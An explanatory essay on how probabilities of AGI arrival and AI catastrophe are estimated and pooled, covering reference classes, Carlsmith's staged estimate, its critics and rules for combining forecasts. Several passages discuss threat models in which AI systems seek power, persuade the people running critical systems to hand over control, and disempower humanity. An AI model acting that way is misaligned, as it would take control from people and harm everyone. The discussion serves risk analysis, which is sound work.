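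*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the whole approach, arguing that extinction from AI is far more unusual than even the collapse of the Soviet Union and that attempts to find a reference class for it have failed. That is a strong reason not to treat 3.75% or 0.032% as a measurement, because both depend more on Freitas-Groff's choices than on his data.

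### Counting years without success

Reference classes can also help forecast when AGI will arrive. One simple approach is to count how long researchers have tried to build it. AI research dates from 1956, so they have tried for about 70 years without success.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This is like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 70 years without a success, the record with these additions has one success in 72 trials, so the chance of success next year is 1 in 72.

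If next year fails too, the chance for the following year falls to 1 in 73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of at least one success is therefore 10 in 81, or about 12%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, identified two serious faults in using Laplace's rule to forecast AGI. The rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. If each trial lasted a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years would have been 99%.

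Davidson's solution was to choose a more realistic chance for the first year. If this is 1 in *N*, then after *n* failed years the chance of success within the next *m* years is:

*m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson preferred an *N* of about 300, based partly on how long other scientific fields had taken to reach ambitious goals and how long mathematicians had taken to settle notable conjectures. After 70 years without AGI, an *N* of 300 gives a 10 in 379 chance, or 2.6%, that it arrives in the next ten. The 70 failures matter little here, lowering the chance for a single year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The long history of failure alone therefore doesn't give much support to the view that AGI is very unlikely in the next decade. Someone who holds that view needs another reason to believe that AGI was always going to be extremely hard.

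Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960, with far more powerful computers. In 2021 Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 in three ways:

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A percentage increase in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
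| A percentage increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The last two methods give higher numbers because research effort and computing power were growing quickly, so Davidson expected many more trials per year than in the past. Suppose that each doubling of computing power is a trial, that the first had a 1 in 100 chance of success, and that 40 doublings have failed. If there are 20 more in the next ten years, the chance of success is 20 in 159, or 13%. If investment collapses and there are only five, the chance falls to 5 in 144, or 3.5%. A forecaster who counts computing power therefore also has to predict how much companies will spend.

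Davidson combined the methods, giving some weight to AGI being impossible, and got 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. He set the weights by intuition.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach "useless" because AI research has no clear-cut first trial. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of identical trials. When he modelled it as a sequence of steps instead, the estimated chance of success was much lower in the early years, but after a few decades the two approaches gave estimates within a factor of two of each other.

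The more serious limitation is that his method deliberately leaves out how good AI has become. In 2021 he thought this omission made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. AI can now do software tasks that take a person about a week, which is a reason to raise his method's estimate.

### Is "outside view" a useful label?

Kokotajlo thinks that forecasters often use the term "outside view" to make a weak argument sound rigorous. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, a method that has done well in forecasting research. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists other things that people had started to call outside views, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He put Cotra's model of AI timelines on both his list of outside views and his list of inside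 views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

Kokotajlo objected that calling these other methods "the outside view" gives them a reputation they don't deserve. Someone who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" may have counted dozens of similar cases or may just find the idea strange. He recommended that people stop using the term and name the method instead. He also distinguished a true reference class, which needs a good number of closely similar cases, from an analogy, which can rely on one or two loosely similar ones. By that standard, most of the comparisons with AI are analogies.

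This criticism applies to people who expect fast change as well as to sceptics. One commenter agreed with Kokotajlo because calling Hanson's growth model an outside view had made it seem stronger than it was, but still found the term useful for arguments based on broad patterns rather than on how something works. Another thought that misuse was a reason to ask people what they meant, not to ban a helpful idea. Kokotajlo called this milder advice "very sensible", though he stood by his original advice.

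Forecasters usually guard against picking a convenient reference class by using several. Critics call the result "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's example with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. Davidson hopes that many weak arguments can together narrow the range of reasonable answers.

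Averaging reference classes works best when they are all evidence about the same question. An average of the chance that a car has a dangerous defect and the share of megafauna that died out is hard to interpret, whatever the weights. Choosing a class is easier when the question is narrower. The history of electricity is useful for estimating how soon hospitals will reorganise their work around AI, but it is little help in judging whether a superhuman system would obey its owners. A forecaster would need evidence about how such systems behave to judge that, and the fate of the megafauna gives only a rough idea of what might happen if the systems didn't obey.

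## Does uncertainty count against extreme scenarios?

Past cases can't settle how likely an extreme outcome from AI is, because each set of comparisons gives a different answer. Many sceptics think this doubt is itself a reason to expect something ordinary. Different writers have supplied different parts of their case, which looks strongest when the parts are put together:

1. An extreme outcome needs many separate things to happen, and the chance that they all happen is small.
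2. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of such an outcome, so high estimates deserve no trust.
3. Dramatic stories attract attention whether or not they are likely, so their popularity is not evidence for them.
4. Nobody foresaw where earlier revolutionary technologies would lead, so any particular story about AI is probably wrong.

If all four claims are true, extreme scenarios seem to deserve very little probability. Sceptics can also argue from history that technologies usually spread slowly and that catastrophes are rare, but the four claims above depend mainly on how little anyone knows.

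### Many steps to one outcome

The first claim relies on multiplication, and the total for six steps depends heavily on the chance of each one, given the ones before:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) used this method to estimate the chance that AI will take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that can make plans and understand what power would let them do. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can realistically be.

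| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
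| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the steps seems far-fetched, but their combined probability is only about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. AI's progress since then is a reason to raise his probability for the first step. Changing it to 95% and keeping the others the same gives a combined probability of 7.5%.

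The fifth figure is harder to judge. Carlsmith put it at only 40% because he expects people to react to serious failures. Companies might recall products, and governments might ban some systems, as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer nuclear power stations. But these reactions take time, so he thinks they are more likely to fail if AI improves very quickly. They could also fail if careful companies lose business to careless ones.

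Small changes to the probability of each step make a large difference to the overall probability. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Six steps at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. He wrote that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Bates, a health economist, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that people who multiply their best guesses overestimate the risk. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject for their probabilities for a similar set of six steps, assuming that AGI is built. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then created 5,000 imaginary forecasts, each by picking one person's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplying them. Just over half of these forecasts were below 3%, and the geometric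 mean of all 5,000 was 1.6%.

Many of the results were low because the answers were multiplied together, so a high answer couldn't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise that.

However, the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% depends on the kind of average used, as Freitas-Groff's combined estimate did. Bates used geometric means for both figures. With ordinary averages, multiplying the average answer for each step gives 9.7%, and the 5,000 forecasts also average 9.7%. The two figures have to match closely because, when the answers are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Uncertainty about the steps therefore didn't lower the ordinary average.

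For someone who has to act, the ordinary average is usually the right one. Suppose half of the bridges in a region have a 1% chance of collapsing and the other half have a 19% chance. A driver who can't tell them apart faces a 10% risk, but the geometric mean, calculated from the odds as Bates did, is only 4.6%. Bates's point that the spread matters too is more useful. About 5% of the imaginary forecasts put the risk at 50% or higher and many put it close to zero, so it would be valuable to find out which group is closer to the real risk.

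### What multiplication can miss

Bates admits the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", meaning it fails if the answers to different questions are linked. They probably are, since someone who thinks AI will be hard to make safe is also likely to think it will be hard to stop. Each imaginary forecast mixed answers from several people, which broke these links.

The steps can also depend on the same underlying fact, which matters more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI is hard to control. If it is, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy to control, each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the six figures gives 5%. The true chance of all six is 27%, because they are all likely if AI is hard to control. Once five steps have happened, AI is almost certainly hard to control, so the sixth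 has about a 90% chance.

Carlsmith's figures assume that the earlier steps have happened, so he avoided the simple version of this mistake. But people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds after several surprises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known people to warn of AI catastrophe, lists this as one cause of what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy".

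Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast about Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president and gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. Trump's early wins had shown that he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed. He also didn't have to pass the last stage, a fight at the party convention, because he already had enough delegates.

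Yudkowsky adds that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so a critic can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages. If an event has a 90% chance and someone divides it into ten equally likely steps, each step has a chance of about 99%. A cautious person who never goes above 90% for any step would put the event's chance at no more than about 35%.

These are good reasons to check a staged estimate, but not to abandon the method. One surprising election is weak evidence, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* acknowledges that a low probability for Trump may have been reasonable in 2015. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen people could ever be revived "egregious". Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before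 anyone called it a fallacy.

Carlsmith also defended splitting a claim into steps. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that people who refuse to do this can overlook how many things the claim requires. Another participant said that good geopolitical forecasters often use such steps, because people tend to exaggerate the chance that a dramatic event will follow from an earlier one, such as a war following a border clash. As a check, Carlsmith reduced his own argument to three steps and again got about 5%. He didn't consider this strong confirmation, since he was already used to his original numbers.

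A different problem is that one outcome can have several causes. If ten independent routes to a catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies this reasoning to whether AI could quickly outperform humans in science and engineering. It lists many advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and claims that any one of them could be enough. This is a good answer to critics who think AI would need all of them. But outperforming people is only one step towards a catastrophe, so the later steps still need their own arguments.

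Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves, so it leaves out, for example, people who use AI to seize power. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how the world might fall into catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching safety can also take many steps. If the chance of avoiding disaster were 99% each year, the chance of avoiding it from 2027 through 2070 would be only 64%.

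Counting routes can mislead as easily as counting steps. If every route to disaster requires AI to surpass humans, and there is a 50% chance that it will, the total probability of disaster can't exceed 50%, however many routes someone lists. Closing one route may also open another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of letting only governments and trusted groups use the most advanced AI, which could prevent some misuse but concentrate power in fewer hands. Forecasters therefore can't simply add up the probabilities of different disasters as if they were fixed.

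So the number of steps in an argument is a poor guide to how likely its conclusion is. To show that catastrophe is improbable, a critic has to find a necessary step that is unlikely even if the earlier steps have happened.

### Estimates without a sound basis

In their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. One is to count past events, but they think no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI.

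Another way is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids, although no one has seen a catastrophic impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency falls as size increases, and can calculate how large an explosion would have to be to darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the main unknowns are future inventions and how people will govern them.

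That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation rather than quantitative models. Some participants imagined AI persuading the people who run critical systems to hand over control, and others imagined it leaving Earth to find resources in space.

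Track records can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But we would need something like a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which was better, because the score depends on the square of the error, and the error here is very small.

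Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to argue that nobody would notice if forecasters exaggerated rare risks. With the Brier score, underestimates would go unnoticed too. If the true risk is 0.5%, a forecaster who says 1% and one who says zero make equally large errors, and both errors barely affect their scores. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore no reason to trust a very low estimate of extinction risk either. Some websites use a logarithmic score, which severely penalizes a forecaster for giving zero to something that happens, but nobody could apply it after an extinction.

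Some forecasters reply that probabilities are still useful for events without close precedents. One reason is that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, so replacing numbers with words hides the disagreement without removing it. Another is that a series of estimates shows how opinion changes as evidence arrives. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

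The Ukraine case shows that people can make useful forecasts without a long list of similar events, but it is much weaker support for estimates of extinction. Forecasters could follow Russian troop movements from week to week, and they knew the question would resolve within about a year. Someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 gets no such feedback. The case is better support for forecasts of earlier signs of danger, such as a major cyberattack carried out by AI. Two people who disagree about extinction can say how likely they think such an attack is and how much it would change their minds, and later events can show whose forecast was closer.

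Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use these estimates, which they say nobody can justify, to restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning companies from releasing AI models openly. They don't object to using the estimates in research or private decisions. They acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but think those who want restrictions have to prove their case.

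That may be a good principle for governments, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could know this if risk estimates are so unreliable, and whether policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. The question is fair because anyone who rejects an estimate of 10% as unjustified must also reject one of 0.01% by the same standards, and the evidence leaves both levels of risk possible.

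### The appeal of dramatic stories

People may often hear about extreme scenarios because such scenarios are exciting, rather than because they are likely. Suppose writers produce 900 stories about gradual change and 100 about sudden change, and readers share each story about sudden change ten times as often as each of the others. More than half of the stories people see will then be about sudden change, though only a tenth of those written are. People who judge probability by how often they hear an idea will overestimate the chance of sudden change.

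The economist Tyler Cowen thinks disaster scenarios also have an advantage in conversation. Destroying something is easier than creating it, and destruction is easier to describe. Explaining how a society would adapt to AI requires describing how schools, courts, companies and families would all change together. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen therefore expects people to become more pessimistic the longer they discuss AI.

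The people who produce the estimates aren't a random sample either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many researchers chose to work on AI because they believed it could change the world. They also suspect that some people state a high probability of doom to show they belong to the AI safety community. Carlsmith acknowledged a similar problem, since most of the people he discussed the risk with were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He tried to allow for this but wasn't sure he had succeeded.

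All of this is a reason to ignore a scenario's popularity, but not to think the scenario false, because dramatic events do happen and a true warning of one would spread for the same reasons. An idea can also lose support by sounding too strange. The blog post *Thinking About AI* observes that extinction by a superintelligence seems so absurd to most people that they dismiss it or soon forget it. Drama may therefore spread the idea while making people less likely to believe it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

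Whether a scenario seems strange also depends on what people are used to. Cowen writes that almost all living Americans have never lived through truly radical technological change, and that most can't imagine what it would be like. If he is right, their sense that a scenario is absurd mainly shows that it differs from the past few decades.

Repeated false alarms can make a warning easier to dismiss. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) compares this to a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The patient takes it and is fine, so the doctor's next warning sounds less convincing. If a dangerous dose exists but nobody knows what it is, a careful doctor will give several false warnings before a correct one.

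Those harmless doses are still evidence that the drug is safe, but they can also raise the estimated risk of the next dose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no dose up to 1,000 mg is dangerous. Otherwise, the danger is equally likely to begin at 100 mg, 200 mg and so on up to 1,000 mg. The first dose then has a 5% chance of harming the patient. After five harmless doses, the chance that the drug is safe up to 1,000 mg has risen from 50% to 67%, but the risk from the next dose has also risen, from 5% to 6.7%. Likewise, people who warned about earlier AI systems should become somewhat less confident that AI is dangerous at all, but the next, more capable system could still be riskier than the last.

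### Does ignorance make safety likely?

Cowen argues mainly that nobody can foresee what AI will do. When printing began, no one knew that it would help bring about the scientific revolution, or that it would later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means regarding every specific scenario as unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many. He also thinks the relative stability of recent decades is ending whatever people decide about AI, so they can't choose to keep things as they are. He favours going ahead with AI, though he has also funded work on making it do what people intend.

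In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People wouldn't know what it would do, but they wouldn't conclude that it was safe.

Alexander wasn't sure why Cowen found uncertainty reassuring, and considered three explanations. One is that Cowen might be relying on a low base rate, since no invention has yet killed everyone. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and people disagree about which past cases resemble AI.

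Or Cowen might think that extinction has about a 1% chance because it is only one of perhaps 100 possibilities. The aliens could instead be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they could all have died long ago. But that figure depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. A person could halve it by listing another 100 harmless reasons for the aliens' visit, without learning anything about the aliens.

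The last explanation is that Cowen gives no weight to a danger until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to some doctors' claim in early 2020 that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so the lack of evidence was little reason to think that it didn't.

Alexander is right that ignorance alone doesn't make extinction unlikely, but his rule for dealing with ignorance isn't reliable either. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. If a person knows nothing about whether AI will cause extinction, create a utopia or change very little, the rule gives these outcomes a total probability of 150%, which is impossible. The result depends on how someone words the question, which is the same fault he found in counting scenarios. Alexander said his 33% estimate for extinction came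 from long thought rather than from this rule, but the starship example doesn't support 33% any more than it supports 3%.

Cowen's comparison with printing also shows less than he suggests. People can sometimes predict a specific danger without knowing a technology's long-term effects. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the* gives the example of a nuclear power station. Engineers can say that a particular design might melt down without knowing how nuclear energy will change society over a century. Whether anyone understands AI well enough to make similar predictions is a technical question, and we can't answer it from the history of printing.

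Cowen links printing to the wars of religion and to the scientific and industrial revolutions, so it isn't an example of an ordinary outcome. He also expects AI to cause great upheaval. His argument is a good reason not to trust a detailed account of that upheaval, but it doesn't support the view that little will change.

In many forecasts, admitting more uncertainty means assigning a higher probability to extreme outcomes. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of AI's effect on the economy follows a bell curve, and the threshold for an extreme effect is two standard deviations above the middle. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the possibilities are.) The chance of reaching that threshold is about 2.3%. If the forecaster decides she knows much less than she thought and doubles the standard deviation, the chance rises to about 16%. The chance of an equally extreme effect in the other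 direction rises by the same amount.

### One story or a whole group of outcomes

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the probability of a specific story with the probability of a general outcome. Suppose there are 40 detailed stories about how AI could transform or destroy society within 20 years, at most one of which can come true, and each has a 0.5% chance. A critic who dismissed any one of them would have a 99.5% chance of being right, but the chance that one of the 40 happens would still be 20%.

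The sceptics' case is therefore strong against anyone confident in a single detailed story. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which he described as "a very specific way things could go". He thought such visions usually turn out wrong, often for reasons nobody had considered.

Uncertainty counts much less against extreme outcomes as a group than against any one scenario. Multiplying the probabilities of one scenario's steps leaves out other routes to catastrophe, and unreliable estimates may be too low as well as too high. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft said that "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism", and noted that a 5% risk of catastrophe means being 95% confident that it won't happen. High confidence that something won't happen can be reasonable if the outcome is very specific. Someone drawing from an urn with balls of 17 colours should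 doubt that the next one will be magenta. But "AI causes a catastrophe of some kind" is more like drawing any one of several colours, and nobody knows how many balls of each colour are in the urn.

The same reasoning applies to people who confidently expect AI to stop improving. Suppose someone predicts that AI in 2030 will be no more capable than it is in 2026. This could happen if larger training runs stopped helping, researchers found no better methods, and AI gave them too little help to change this. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three would be 34%. As with catastrophe, there are other possible causes, such as a war that cut off the supply of chips or a strict international ban. A plateau is therefore possible too, but anyone sure of one needs evidence about these causes and can't rely on the general difficulty of prediction.

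## How much weight should extreme views get?

Informed people still disagree by factors of 100 or more about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone who needs a single number can trust one forecaster or pool several forecasts. When forecasts differ this much, the choice of pooling rule can affect the resulting number more than what most of the forecasters said.

### Four answers from the same five forecasts

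Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 80%. The mean is 18.8% and the median is 3%. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts, is 4.7%.

Freitas-Groff and Bates both used another rule, the geometric mean of odds. A forecast of 80% is odds of 4 (80 to 20), and one of 10% is odds of about 0.11. The rule takes the fifth root of the five odds multiplied together:

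(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0309 × 0.111 × 4)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0425

Odds of 0.0425 are a probability of 4.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer.

| Rule | Original forecasts | If the lowest falls to one in a million | If the highest rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.8% | 18.8% | 22.6% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Trimmed mean | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.1% | 1.1% | 7.5% |

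The forecaster who said 80% supplies about 85% of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds responds to extreme forecasts at both ends, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero, whatever the others say. The median and the trimmed mean don't change when the highest or lowest forecast becomes more extreme, even if there is a good reason for it.

The right rule for combining forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each rule gives the correct probability. The mean is correct when one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance for the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

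The geometric mean of odds can be correct when forecasters exaggerate. Suppose two people start from even odds and find separate pieces of evidence, each of which justifies odds of 4 to 1. Both overreact and report 16 to 1. The geometric mean of their reports is 16 to 1, which is also what the two pieces of evidence justify together.

For AI risk, the arithmetic mean suits a reader who thinks one school of thought is basically right but can't tell which. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if every forecaster has some valid information and the very low forecasts rest on strong evidence.

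The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives two other reasons to use the mean. First, an unreliable forecaster can do only limited damage to it. With five forecasters, one person can never move the mean by more than 20 percentage points. Second, the mean keeps the probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. The mean gives each a third.

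Forecasting records slightly favour the geometric mean of odds. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts had improved every method's score by about twice the gap between these methods. When *ForecastBench* (2024) pooled forecasts from three AI models, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.194 and the median 0.197, a difference far too small to show which is better.

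One reason for the small advantage may be that an uninformative forecast distorts a mean more than it distorts an average of log-odds. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that makes five attempts at a question it would normally answer with 95%. If one attempt fails and produces an uninformative forecast, taking the mean lowers the combined forecast by about nine points, while averaging the log-odds lowers it by only about four.

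We can learn little from these tests about the five forecasts above. When every forecast is between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than three percentage points. They differ greatly only when some forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, and researchers have few resolved questions with such forecasts.

### Why forecasters push the average away from 50%

Even when several forecasters agree, their shared answer may be too cautious. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. Two people see heads, so each gives a 2/3 chance that it's the two-headed coin, because that coin is twice as likely to show heads as the fair one.

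If both watched the same flip, the pooled answer is still 2/3. But if they watched different flips of the same coin, it came up heads twice. That is four times as likely with the two-headed coin as with a fair one, so the answer is 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right answer in both.

All four pooling rules give 2/3 even when the two people saw different flips. Each person's forecast is cautious because they haven't seen the other's flip, and averaging keeps that caution even though the evidence has been combined. Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which usually means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. Squaring odds of 2 gives 4, or a probability of 4/5. For the five disaster forecasts, a power of 1.5 would lower the pooled probability from 4.1% to 0.9%.

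How far an average forecast should be made more extreme, or "extremized", depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) both recommend little extremizing for a team that works closely together and much more for forecasts from widely different sources. People who forecast AI have mostly read the same benchmark results, studied the same METR charts and argued about the same few scenarios. Agreement among ten of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with separate information, and there is little reason to make their average more extreme.

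Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction, because 50% isn't always the right starting point. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start from a base rate of 10% and, on separate evidence, move to 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3. Together, the evidence should triple the odds twice, raising the forecast to 50%. Extremizing by squaring their pooled odds would instead lower it to 10%, where both experts started.

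When forecasting rare disasters, many forecasters start from a low base rate and revise it upwards. A better correction would push the pooled forecast away from the base rate, but people disagree about the base rate of an AI catastrophe.

Extremizing has had mixed results in practice. In a 2014 study of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, Satopää and colleagues found that it improved accuracy, with the best power between about 1.2 and 3.9. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

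### When to trust an outlier

Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied with two cases that show why no formula can replace judgement about the people involved. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a bargain. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 20 million, which is much more sensible.

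In the other case, which has the same numbers, ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch, within a year, a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine of them see how long the sequence is and guess 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up in a database and found that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and so says 1 in 10. This time the other nine should change their estimates.

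The tenth person deserves extra weight when they have evidence that the others lack. A reader can judge an outlier by asking how much more likely the person would be to hold that view if it were true than if it were false. Suppose the reader thinks a danger has a 3% chance of being real. If an expert would warn about it 60% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, the warning multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the reader's estimate to 27%. If the expert would warn 90% of the time when it is real and 80% when it isn't, the warning raises the estimate only to 3.4%.

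An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased system may have private evidence. Outsiders often can't check it, as with the redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they have to ask whether the person has been right about similar claims before.

A relevant track record is a good guide to a forecaster's accuracy when one exists. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 55,463 explanations that people wrote for their forecasts in a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. A language model scored each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. These scores helped predict which forecasters would be accurate, but the forecasters' accuracy in the previous year was a better predictor.

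An outlier also deserves more attention if the forecaster describes a mechanism, because other people can then look for weak steps in it. But a good explanation is only modest evidence that a forecast is accurate. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between the quality of an explanation, as their method measured it, and the accuracy of the individual forecast it accompanied. The scores were much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than for telling good ones from excellent ones.

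People also tend to rate longer explanations more highly. In the same tournament, human ratings of an explanation had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of its length, which had almost no relation to the forecast's accuracy. A detailed story about how AI kills everyone, or an essay on why it never could, therefore deserves no extra weight for being long.

Selection and incentives are two reasons to give an extreme view less weight. If 1,000 people study a risk and only the 20 most alarmed write books about it, a reader of those books will find agreement that doesn't exist among the 1,000. The head of an AI company can raise money by predicting fast progress, and a well-known sceptic can lose an audience by admitting to a change of mind. Such incentives don't make a forecast wrong, but they make it less informative, because the person had a reason to make it whatever the evidence showed.

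Copied opinions are harder to notice, and they can distort even the median. Suppose four friends of the forecaster who said 80% repeat that number without studying the question. There are now nine forecasts but no new information. The median jumps from 3% to 80%, the mean rises to 46%, and the geometric mean of odds rises to 24%. Anyone pooling these forecasts should count the five 80% forecasts as one.

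### Hedgehogs and foxes

The best-known evidence against people with one strong theory comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s, Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts and waited to see which came true. As a group, the specialists did little better than "dart-throwing chimps", in the words of Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

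Tetlock found that experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they knew. He divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea, while foxes draw on many ideas and more readily admit exceptions. The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs were overconfident and did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away facts that didn't fit their idea.

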